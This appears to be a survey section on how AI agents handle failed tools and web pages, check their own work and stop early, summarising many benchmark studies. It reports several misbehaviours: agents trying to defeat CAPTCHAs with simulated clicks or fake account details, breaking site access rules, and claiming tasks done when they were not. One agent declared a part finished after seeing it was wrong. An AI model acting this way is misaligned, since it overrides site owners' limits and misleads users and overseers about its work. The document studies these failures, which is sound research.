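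In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to correct failed calls. They add a realistic error message to a failed call and let the model try several times from that point. Some of these attempts usually succeed, so the model can learn from them. On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, this raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points compared with ordinary GRPO, and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. Accuracy reached only 44.0% when every failure got the same generic error message.

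In one file-handling task, the model trained with ordinary GRPO responded to a wrong path by inventing an argument the tool didn't have. The model trained with Fission-GRPO searched for the file and then corrected the path.

### Unfamiliar tools and failures

Fission-GRPO is the training method with the best evidence of carrying over to new tools. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on customer-service benchmarks with different tools and simulated users. With Fission-GRPO instead of ordinary GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 39.1% to 51.3% on one set of shopping tasks and from 52.5% to 55.0% on telecom tasks. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained less than a point on the same shopping tasks. These benchmarks measure overall success, so some of the gains may come from making fewer mistakes rather than recovering from them better.

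The training in *BENCH2ROBUST* carried over only slightly to other kinds of task. After training on shopping tasks, Qwen3-4B gained 2.7 points on airline tasks with faults and 1.5 on the Berkeley tasks, but showed no clear change on telecom tasks. When Chen and colleagues also supplied a guide written for the new tools, the gains rose to 9.0 points on airline tasks and 5.0 on the Berkeley tasks. A new tool's substitutes and retry rules are therefore worth adding to the prompt, whether or not the model has had recovery training.

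Neither study tested new kinds of failure separately. Vuddanti and colleagues did, using errors that weren't among their stored examples, and report that *PALADIN* kept 95.2% of its recovery performance on unfamiliar tools. But for all four models, the recovery rates in this test match those in the main test to one decimal place. It is unclear whether the two sets of rates were measured separately, so this result is weak evidence that the training works for new failures.

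Training agents to give up at the right time is harder still. Chen and colleagues included impossible tasks in their training but didn't reward agents for stopping correctly, because they worried the agents would learn to stop too early. They also left impossible tasks out of the final test, since the original benchmarks give no credit for recognising that a task can't be done.

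## Web pages that do not load or cannot be reached

When an agent opens a web page, the model receives the page's text, a screenshot or both. If the page fails, it receives whatever appears instead, such as an error message, a login form or a nearly blank screen. Most failures have a recognisable sign and a sensible next step:

| What went wrong | Sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The browser can't connect | A browser error page, or a timeout | Wait and reload. If other sites fail too, report that the connection is down |
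| The server has a fault | 500, 502, 503 or 504 | Wait and reload, then look for an archived or official copy |
| The page's scripts haven't run | Menus and a footer around an empty space, or "Loading..." | Wait, reload, or open the page in a full browser |
| A cookie notice covers the page | A consent box in front of the text | Refuse optional cookies and continue, or ask the user if the site insists on them |
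| The site requires a login or payment | A sign-in form, or an opening paragraph followed by a subscription offer | Find a free official copy, or ask the user to log in |
| The site suspects an automated visitor | A CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs), or 403 with "unusual traffic" | Use another permitted source, or ask the user to complete the test |
| The site has removed or moved the page | 404 or 410 | Search the site for a new address, then try a web archive |
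| An error page arrives with a success code | 200, but with very little text or with the home page in place of the article | Treat it as the failure that the text describes |

Reloading needs the same limits and growing delays as any other retry.

An agent can also mistake its own error for a fault in the website. *FocusMem* (2026) includes a checklist for deciding whether a website obstructed an agent. The checklist excludes dialogs that the agent's own click opened and pages that lack the answer. Reloading won't help in those cases, so the agent should try a different link or search.

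### Logins, paywalls and CAPTCHAs

Site owners set these limits on purpose, and an agent should respect them. It can instead use another source it is allowed to access, such as a free copy of a paywalled article in a university repository. If only the user can open the page, the agent should ask the user for help.

According to *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of blocked web pages, an agent may log in with details that the user supplied for the task. It must not solve a CAPTCHA, extract text hidden behind a paywall, disguise its identity or open pages that the site's robots.txt file, a list of rules for automated visitors, disallows.

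Agents can respond differently to the same kind of CAPTCHA. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that Claude's Chrome agent refused to solve one kind in 20 separate attempts. Another agent, Skyvern, sometimes responded to that kind by reloading the page in an apparently endless loop or entering made-up details to create an account.

Switching to another site can also defeat the purpose of the task. In one run in *ClawBench* (2026), an agent applying for a rental on Zillow, a property site, encountered a CAPTCHA. It recognized the CAPTCHA, tried to get past it with simulated mouse and touch events, and then moved to a different rental site, where it submitted nothing. A fact may be available on several sites, but this application had to go through Zillow, so the agent should have asked the user to complete the CAPTCHA.

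CAPTCHAs also make success rates on live websites hard to compare. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that some evaluations count CAPTCHAs as failures and others don't report them.

### Error pages with a success code

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often a success code is misleading by requesting 7,293 web pages with a simple program that downloads a page without running its scripts. About 60% returned the success code 200. Zhang classed 20.9% of those as unusable, using an AI model's labels and a comparison with the same page in a full browser. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a closer review of part of the data reduced the estimate for that part from 25.5% to 20.0%.

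On popular sites, the most common problem was a page with its menus and footer but little or none of its main content. Other responses contained a CAPTCHA, a refusal, or the home page in place of the requested article. Zhang also requested random addresses that didn't exist, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200 (success) status for them too.

Simple checks caught most of these responses. The best combination flagged a response if any of the following was true:

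- it had fewer than 930 characters of text
- a link to a specific page had led to the home page
- its text resembled what the same site returned for a made-up address

These checks caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones. The 86% includes responses to made-up addresses, which are easier to catch; for real pages alone, it was 79%. Most of the misses were pages whose menus contained enough text to pass the length test. Qwen3-32B, which judged the text without special training, caught only 57% because it accepted most of the empty page frames as content.

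A flagged page may load properly in a full browser, which runs the page's scripts, but the median page took 19.7 seconds in the browser, compared with 1.6 seconds with the simple program. In a simulation, using the browser only for flagged pages produced usable content for 81.4% of pages, at an average of 5.8 seconds each. Using it for every page took an average of 20.6 seconds and produced usable content for 80.3%, slightly fewer because some pages worked only with the simple program. The selective approach still let through unusable responses for 7.8% of all pages.

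Error pages can also distort checks of whether a source supports a claim. Zhang reopened sources cited for claims in an existing dataset. When every response with HTTP status code 200 was counted as the real page, 21.9% of the sources that had once supported their claim no longer appeared to. Excluding the unusable responses lowered this to 5.8%. An agent that makes this mistake could tell a user that a source doesn't support a claim when it has read only a CAPTCHA page. Zhang recommends that page-fetching tools label each result with a type, such as content, CAPTCHA or empty frame, so that agents don't have to rely on the status code.

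### Failures that a reload would fix

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested how agents cope with temporary failures. It adds failures to existing benchmarks through a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and the website. The proxy decrypts each response and can delay or replace it. The researchers can choose which pages fail and how often, without changing the agent or the website.

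The proxy simulated three kinds of failure. For a network error, it waited ten seconds and returned an error page. For a server error, it returned code 500. For a script failure, it held back the page's scripts for ten seconds, which left buttons and images broken or missing.

The tests covered three agents, all running GPT-4o. SteP worked on WebArena, a set of simulated sites such as a shop and a forum. The other two were the standard agents for REAL, which has replicas of popular sites, and WebVoyager, which uses live ones. In some runs, the prompt advised the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

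| | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, with advice | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, with advice | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

SteP mostly stopped too soon. It took an average of 12.6 steps without faults but only 3.2 after a network error. WebVoyager's agent handled server errors better because its software sends it to Google when a page fails, where it could continue the task.

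The advice to refresh helped in most cases, but the size of the gain on WebVoyager after server errors is uncertain because it is 11 points in the paper's results table and 0.25% in its text.

Delayed scripts made little difference on WebVoyager, whose live sites load many scripts, but delays of more than five seconds clearly hurt the agents on WebArena and REAL. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current agents probably recover more often than in these tests.

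### Retry buttons and clicks that do nothing

Some pages show a loading error with a retry button that only brings back the same error. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "Retry Loop" and lists it among 42 kinds of interface trouble. Agents in this benchmark had only ten steps per run, so a few useless presses left them little chance to try another route.

The researchers gave seven agents three attempts at each task, both with and without these problems. Timing problems reduced the share of tasks completed at least once by 35.3% relative to normal conditions, compared with 16.0% for changes in a page's appearance. The timing problems included retry loops, long loading times, fake progress bars and incoming phone calls, so the 35.3% figure doesn't measure the effect of retry loops alone.

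Wu and colleagues suggest that agents check whether each action had its intended effect and watch for repeated states. For example, an agent can compare the page before and after it presses a button. If the same error keeps returning, the agent should look for the content elsewhere.

A page can also load normally and then ignore the agent's actions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, built ten simulated websites with 149 tasks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Code checked whether each run reached a series of checkpoints, such as opening the right page or filling in a form:

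| Condition | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Normal website | about 54% |
| Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46.1% |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | 26.2% |

The human testers passed every checkpoint in all conditions. When buttons needed a double click and there was no notice, 96% of the agents' runs contained the same action at least twice in a row, and one run repeated an action 92 times. Repeating a click makes sense if clicks fail at random, but here a single click could never work.

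Agents often reported success when they had failed, even on the normal websites. Under the changed click rules, they claimed to have completed up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had. After submitting a form, an agent should therefore look for evidence that the submission went through, such as an order number.

### When the page stays unavailable

In AgentHeal, the requested page stays blocked for the whole run, so reloading never helps. The user gives the agent a link and asks for something from that page, such as a figure from a journal article. Liu and colleagues sort the possible replacements into three groups:

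- A copy contains the same version of the same work, such as an archived snapshot of a deleted page.
- Another version is the same work at a different stage, such as an early draft of a published article. Its figures may differ.
- A look-alike has a similar title or topic but is a different work, or comes from a source that the agent can't verify.

If the agent can reach a copy of the page, it must answer from a copy. If it can reach only a different version, it may use that version but must disclose the difference. If it can reach neither, it must leave the answer blank and explain what blocked the page, or ask the user for help if only the user can open it. A run fails if the agent breaks any access rule.

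The researchers wrote 225 requests for a simulated web and tested each with the page available, with it blocked but a legitimate replacement available elsewhere, and with it blocked and no replacement. The simulated search engine ranked look-alikes highly, while the real replacements were in places such as web archives and scholarly indexes. Each version and look-alike contained a different value, so the researchers could trace an answer to its source. They also recorded 180 blocked pages from the real web.

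Across 13 models, the average success rate fell from 89.4% when the page was available to 43.7% when it was blocked. Half of the blocked tasks had no replacement, so an agent that always gave up and correctly explained why would have scored 50%, which is higher than the average model's score.

| Model | Success on blocked tasks | Found a legitimate replacement | Reported correctly that there was none | Broke access rules |
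|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 56.9% | 27.6% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.8% | 48.7% | 78.2% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57.8% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 27.1% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 43.7% | 35.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |

Claude Haiku and DeepSeek had similar overall scores for different reasons. Claude Haiku found few replacements but usually stopped correctly when there were none, while DeepSeek found more replacements but also gave more bad answers. MiniMax found replacements more often than average but rarely reported that there were none.

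The agents' main errors were accepting look-alikes with matching titles, using another version without disclosing it, and failing to ask the user for help. When look-alikes or other versions appeared alongside the best source, agents handled the task correctly 31.9% of the time. Many also wasted effort when no replacement existed. DeepSeek averaged more than 37 steps in these cases, while Claude Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol each averaged fewer than ten.

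Models did better on pages from the real web, with a 63.4% success rate. They found a replacement in 70.1% of cases where one existed, partly because searching for the title was sometimes enough. But they also broke the access rules more often, in 17.7% of runs.

In the simulated web, DeepSeek did better with a longer prompt that listed the access rules and explained how to report a replacement source. Its success on blocked tasks rose from 57.8% to 70.7%, and its rule-breaking fell from 11.0% to 8.3%. The test doesn't show which part of the prompt helped more.

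### Example: an official statistics page fails

Suppose a user asks for a country's unemployment rate for July to September 2026 and links to the national statistics office's press release of 12 November. The page returns 503, and several spaced reloads don't help. The agent then finds three other sources, each with a different figure:

| Source | Figure | Why it might be wrong | What the answer must disclose |
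|---|---|---|---|
| A search snippet, the preview text under a search result | 4.6% | It may describe an earlier quarter or an old version of the page | The figure comes from a search preview, and the agent couldn't open the page or confirm the period |
| A news article | 4.7% | The reporter may have rounded the figure or used a different age group | The article's publisher and date, and that the agent couldn't check it against the official figures |
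| The statistics office's own data file | 4.8% | The office may have revised the figure since the press release | The press release was unavailable, the file's name and date, and any revision |

The snippet is the weakest source, and the agent should use it mainly to find a page it can open. Liu and colleagues count an answer as fabricated if its value appears only in sources the agent never opened.

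The news article is better because the agent can read it in full and check which period it covers. Under AgentHeal's rules, it would probably count as a look-alike because it is a different work from the press release. A user who needs only a rough figure might still accept it, as long as the agent doesn't present it as the official release.

The data file is the best of the three. It comes from the same office, and its labels should show the period, the age group and whether the figure is seasonally adjusted. If the office has revised the figure, the file will have the revised version, which suits a user who wants the latest estimate. An archived copy of the press release would be better for a user who wants to know what the office announced on 12 November.

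If the file shows a revision, the agent could answer: "The seasonally adjusted unemployment rate for July to September 2026 was 4.8%. The press release you linked to was unavailable (error 503), so I used the statistics office's data file, updated on 26 November. The office has revised this figure since the press release, so the release may give a different number."

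## Whether agents can check their own work

Before an agent stops, it can check its result for mistakes, whether that result is an answer, a file or a changed database. How many mistakes it finds depends largely on whether the check gives it new information.

| Check | New information | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model rereads its answer | None from outside | The model repeats a false belief, or "corrects" an answer that was right |
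| The model runs a test or query that could prove it wrong | The output of the test | The test is too weak, or the model has misunderstood the task and builds the same mistake into the test |
| A second model reviews the work | A fresh reading, and anything the reviewer looks up with its own tools | The reviewer believes a confident summary, or excuses a real fault |
| Code checks the final state | A measurement of the result against a fixed rule | No rule covers the requirement that the agent missed |

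Some systems mix these methods. For example, the Monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues uses both a second model and checks in code to compare answers with tool results.

### Recalling a file and opening it

Suppose the agent in the sales example has to verify its report before it finishes. It can do this in two ways:

- It looks back through its history, finds its call to the file writer and the confirmation, and concludes that the report exists and contains the figure of 36,000 euros.
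- It opens the file. If the file writer confirmed the call without saving anything, the agent gets "No such file". If the file still contains an earlier draft, the agent sees the old figure.

The agent has to open the file to check that the report exists. Rereading the history can't reveal a missing report, because the history would look the same either way. Opening the file doesn't show whether 36,000 is the right total, so the agent also has to recompute the total from the sales data.

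Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe a run in which GPT-5 skipped this kind of check. The agent had to build a website inside a repository, a project folder whose changes are tracked by the program git. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, which the agent took as success, but it was still in the wrong folder and built the whole site there. The first error appeared at step 23, when git reported that the folder was not a repository. A single command to print the current folder's name after step 2 would have shown the mistake.

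### The early dispute over self-criticism

Two 2023 papers reported gains from self-criticism. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, often several times. In Reflexion, an agent criticises a failed attempt and tries again. But *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) found that, without outside feedback, models often failed to improve their reasoning and sometimes did worse.

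Part of the disagreement was about what counts as self-correction. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes Reflexion as retrying with feedback signals, so the agent gets outside information, whereas Huang and colleagues tested models that could see only their own answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, add that some of the reported gains relied on access to the correct answers. With that access, a model can revise only its wrong answers and avoid spoiling right ones, but an agent at work doesn't have it.

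According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no cases where models successfully corrected their own work when prompted to give themselves feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

### Rereading with newer models

A second look can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones, and the balance depends on how good the model was to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this as a formula:

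change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here a is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% accuracy. It corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right ones wrong. But it started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so it gained 3.7 percentage points from corrections, lost 4.8 from new errors, and ended 1.1 points lower. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 50%, it would have gained about 15 points. Accuracy stays the same when a = r / (r + h), which is 87% here.

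Zhang tested 29 open models on up to three tasks each. Having the models revise every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-task combinations. Instructions that pushed a model harder to change its answer did more harm than good.

*MatSciBench* (2025) found the same pattern in materials science questions. When five models that answered without extended reasoning reviewed their answers, they improved 233 and worsened 342. In about 70% of the worsened answers, the model had identified a problem that didn't exist. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, where more of the first answers were right.

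Rereading works much better when the question contains everything needed to check the answer. Stav and colleagues gave five models logic puzzles that involved setting each variable to true or false so that a formula came out true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Rereading removed about two thirds of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on their other question sets. The strongest models they tested, two versions of Gemini Pro, rose from 97% to 100% on the puzzles but gained only about one percentage point on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

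Models that reason at length may have done much of this reconsidering before they give their first answer. When Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised its answers to school arithmetic problems in Zhang's tests, it corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong, although many of its attempts hit a length limit before it had finished reasoning. *SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models on 248 decisions from real research projects. Each model chose between an AI agent's original plan and a senior researcher's correction. Reconsidering the choice didn't consistently improve accuracy, and models sometimes switched from the better plan to the agent's original mistake. These decisions were difficult, since the study mostly kept those on which model responses disagreed.

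There is less evidence for agents that use tools. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared a plain agent with a Reflexion agent, which also reflects on its failures, on 20 tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets. Both ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gupta reworded the instructions, added irrelevant details, and made tools fail in half of the runs.

| | Plain agent | Reflecting agent |
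|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed with the most heavily reworded instructions | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Recoveries from tool errors | 38 of 47 | 35 of 52 |
| Extra tool calls after an error | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Gupta concludes that simpler agents are more robust under stress. The evidence for this is weak because the gap in the first row is three runs out of 80 and the model was already old when the study appeared. But the results contain no evidence that reflection made the agent more robust.

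### Tests that could prove the agent wrong

Current agents almost always test their work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. In every run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, repeated the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system, and graded the result with the benchmark's official tests. This showed whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it.

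The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, although the harness didn't tell them to. The table shows what came of it:

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions caught by the first checks | Caught errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
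| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agent's own checks were correct.

The small Qwen model caught a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did, probably because its errors were more obvious. The stronger models did better mainly at repairing the errors they found, and they also kept checking after the first round. The table counts only that first round, and repairing the errors caught in it accounts for about 19 points of GPT-5.5's 29-point improvement. Most of the other 10 or so points must have come from errors that the agent noticed later.

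In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a mathematical proof in Coq, whose compiler accepts only valid proofs. The agent wrote the missing steps and compiled the file, but the compiler rejected one step and showed the equation that didn't match. The agent replaced that step, and the file then compiled without an error. This was a good check because, unlike a test the agent writes for itself, the compiler applies rules that don't depend on whether the agent judges the proof correct.

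Other studies point to poor checks rather than missing ones. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, analysed 310 runs (100 by Gemini-3-Flash, 105 by Kimi-K2 and 105 by GPT-OSS-120B) from IT-Bench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems. They labelled each run using a list of 14 failure patterns, and wrong verification was the strongest predictor of failure across the three models. For Gemini-3-Flash, it was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful runs. The agent often found the right signals but stopped before comparing them with the state of the system.

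Sebin and colleagues list wrong verification among the flaws that agents can recover from, because it also appears in successful runs. They advise keeping a run open until a tool supplies evidence of success, such as a cleared alert.

In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues put errors of this kind in their own category. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covered about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. They divided the failures into errors in planning and acting, monitoring progress, and evaluating the outcome. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families. They call for training that gives agents feedback on individual steps, not just on the final result.

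Luo and colleagues tried training that focuses on checking. A small model worked until it had a complete solution, and a stronger model then tested and repaired that solution. They trained the small model only on the stronger model's testing and repairs. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 46.4% to 63.3%, compared with 55.1% after training on complete runs by the stronger model. The small model probably learned more because the demonstrations dealt with the kinds of mistakes it makes.

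### Making the check compulsory

An agent can have a good test and still not use it when it is needed. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave agents false tool results on math problems. Accuracy returned to 100% when the agents had to check the results, but stayed at 80% when checking was optional, partly because they checked too rarely.

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, separated the effect of having measurements from the effect of having to look at them. Their agents wrote code that builds mechanical parts, such as a plate with four holes, from a written specification. In some conditions, the harness measured each version of the part and returned its dimensions, but not the target values or a verdict. The agent had to compare the dimensions with the specification itself. Four models made 156 attempts in each condition:

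| Condition | Correct, out of the parts declared finished | Looked valid and declared finished, but wrong | Correct, out of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 64.1% | 14.1% | 64.1% |
| Measurements, but the agent may finish without seeing those of its latest version | 67.6% | 9.0% | 64.1% |
| Measurements, and the agent must see those of its latest version before finishing | 96.0% | 3.2% | 77.6% |
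| A second copy of the model sees the measurements and decides | 95.5% | 2.6% | 61.5% |

Measurements alone barely improved the reliability of the agents' claims. Most of the gain came when the harness blocked an agent from finishing until it had seen the dimensions of its final version. The fall from 9.0% to 3.2% is a difference of only nine parts and could be chance, but the rise in reliability from 67.6% to 96.0% is too large to be chance. Some of that rise may have other causes, since the researchers ran two of the four models three months apart in these two conditions. With the rule, each attempt used about 13 times as much input text as a single attempt without measurements.

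Even a compulsory check can't help an agent that ignores the result. One DeepSeek agent had to make a sleeve 30 mm long with a hole all the way through. The harness reported that the hole was 15 mm deep. In its last message, the agent noted that this was half the required length but still declared the part finished.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar difference between successful and failed runs on command-line tasks with seven models from 2025. About three quarters of both kinds of run showed signs of an error. Among these, agents responded in time to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. In 28% of the failed runs, after the agent had lost any realistic chance of recovering, it spent most of its remaining steps on checks.

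### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer that starts afresh has no memory of doing the work. *Cross-Context Review* cites a 2026 study in which models corrected a mistake when it came from someone else but missed the same mistake in their own output. The average "blind spot" was 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning. Opening a new session or using another model might avoid this problem.

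A reviewer that reads only the agent's transcript learns little about what the agent changed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked five models to spot customer-service runs in which the agent reported success but the database showed otherwise. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. No model scored above 0.65 with any of five prompts, or when given the full task specification.

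The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to take confident closing messages as evidence that the work was complete. A simple program that Advani trained on the wording of labelled runs reached 0.83 on new tasks, so the transcripts did contain clues. These judges are no longer among the best models, but a better model still couldn't check a database without access to it.

A reviewer also needs to know the task's requirements. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and predict whether the agent had already made an error it wouldn't recover from. It detected 18.2% of the runs with such an error when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. About 82% of its warnings were right, but they usually came only once the run was already lost.

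In the test with mechanical parts, the second copy of the model had both the specification and the measurements, and its approvals were about as reliable as those of an agent that had to look at the measurements itself. But it held back 11 correct parts and didn't increase the number of correct ones. Most of the failed attempts in this setup never produced a valid part. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest this happened because the model writing the code received the checker's comments instead of the original error output. An agent that receives a reviewer's comments should also receive the raw test results.

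### Anthropic's builder and evaluator

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system that uses one agent to build an application and another to evaluate it. Agents that graded their own work had confidently praised it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst for visual design, which has no definitive test of quality. A separate evaluator was also lenient at first, but the engineer found it much easier to make it sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

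The engineer began with web pages and replaced the question "Is this design beautiful?" with four criteria:

- design quality: whether colours, type and layout form a coherent whole
- originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices or just uses standard templates
- craft: whether spacing, contrast and similar details are right
- functionality: whether people can find their way around and complete tasks

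The first two criteria counted for more because Claude already did well on the others. The evaluator received examples with detailed scores and a web browser tool that let it use the page before grading it. The builder revised the page in response to each evaluation, for five to 15 rounds that took up to four hours in total.

For whole applications, the engineer added a planner that turned a short request into a full specification. The builder worked on one feature at a time. Before starting each one, it agreed with the evaluator on what "done" would mean and how to test it. One feature, a level editor for games, had 27 test criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would. If any score fell below a set limit, the builder had to fix the problems.

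The evaluator needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs it found real faults, concluded they didn't matter, and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Even then, it missed small layout faults and bugs in less prominent features.

In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a program for making video games. A single agent's version looked reasonable, but the game's characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system, which included a planner and an evaluator, produced a game that the engineer could play, at more than 20 times the cost. Each setup was tried only once, and the planner may also have helped, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

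Newer models made parts of the system unnecessary. An earlier version had to clear the context window regularly and hand the work to a fresh agent. The engineer removed this step with Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer had to work on one feature at a time, and the evaluator reviewed the application at the end instead of after every feature. The engineer kept the planner because the builder attempted too little without it.

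The evaluator still found serious gaps in a music program that Opus 4.6 built in about four hours for $124. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button captured no sound. Claude can't hear, though, so the evaluator was less useful for judging the music itself. The engineer concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't do a task reliably alone, and is unnecessary for easier work.

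### What code misses

An agent's confident message doesn't affect the result of code that measures the final state, but the code tests only what someone thought to include. Rodrigues and colleagues used code to grade their mechanical parts and later tightened its rules, for example to test the depth of each hole. One plate had passed although its holes went only 5 mm into 8 mm of material. When they regraded 519 attempts, 18 changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass.

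Code can also enforce the wrong reading of an ambiguous request. The specification for an L-shaped bracket didn't make clear whether its 40 mm depth included the thickness of the upright wall. The checking code included it. A mechanical engineer, who graded the parts without seeing the code's results, did not, and passed nine of the 13 brackets that agents had declared finished but the code had marked wrong. Excluding the bracket lowered the share of parts declared finished but marked wrong from 14.1% to 11.1% for agents without measurements, and from 3.2% to 1.4% for agents that had to look at measurements. The benefit of requiring agents to look at measurements therefore doesn't depend on how that specification is read.

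## How often agents stop before the work is done, and why

Premature termination means ending a run while required work remains and the agent could still do it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) gives a formal rule that counts a run as premature if the agent's last output doesn't meet the end conditions in its instructions. This rule doesn't depend on whether the agent could have continued, so it also flags agents that stopped because the task was impossible.

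Suppose the company in the sales example wants nine reports, one for each month from January to September. The record of the run separates premature termination from four other outcomes:

| Outcome | Test from the record |
|---|---|
| Premature termination | The agent gave a final answer with reports missing, although its tools worked and it had budget left |
| Running out of budget | The harness cut the run off at a limit on time, text or tool calls, before the agent gave a final answer |
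| Rightly giving up | A permanent failure blocked the missing reports, the agent tried the permitted alternatives, and its answer reports the problem |
| Pausing to ask the user | The last message asks a question or offers to continue, and the agent hasn't declared the task finished |
| Continuing after the task is finished | All nine reports exist and the agent has given its answer, but more reasoning or tool calls follow |

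Pauses are easy to misread because many harnesses end the run whenever the agent sends a message without a tool call. A question to the user and a false claim of success therefore end the run in the same way, and the only way to distinguish them is to read the message.

A run that reaches its limit may also have been hopeless for some time, in which case an agent with better judgment would have given up earlier. *BAGEN* (2026) had models predict during a run whether they could still finish within budget. In failed runs of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

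Other agents stop with almost all of their budget unused. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports 60 runs in which agents tried to turn their abilities into something cheaper to run. In 21 runs the budget ran out, and in the other 39 the agent ended the run by marking the task complete. One agent submitted a partial file of 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process).

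### Business tasks of growing size

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope as a task gets longer. Its 1,050 simulated business tasks cover finance, equipment maintenance, social media campaigns, logistics, research, documentation and manufacturing. Each task consists of smaller jobs, and later jobs use the results of earlier ones.

A program with fixed rules first completed every task using the agents' tools, which proved the tasks were possible. The researchers measured a task's size by the number of tokens in that program's tool calls and results, which ranged from up to 64,000 in the smallest group to about a million in the largest. A documentation task grew from 6–10 pages to 52–105.

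Each agent could make as many tool calls as the program had made, plus half the number it had used for business operations. If the program made 1,000 calls and 600 of them were business operations, the agent could make 1,300.

The benchmark has two scores. Local-goal completion is the share of individual jobs done, such as bookings made or pages published. Task success also requires the whole to fit together, for example with a final review of the accounts. The table shows both for the smallest and largest tasks:

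| Model | Local goals met, smallest | Local goals met, largest | Tasks completed, smallest | Tasks completed, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |
| Average | 90.4% | 46.8% | 75.5% | 22.3% |

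In six of the seven business areas, agents met more goals on the largest tasks than on the smallest, but the total number of goals grew much faster.

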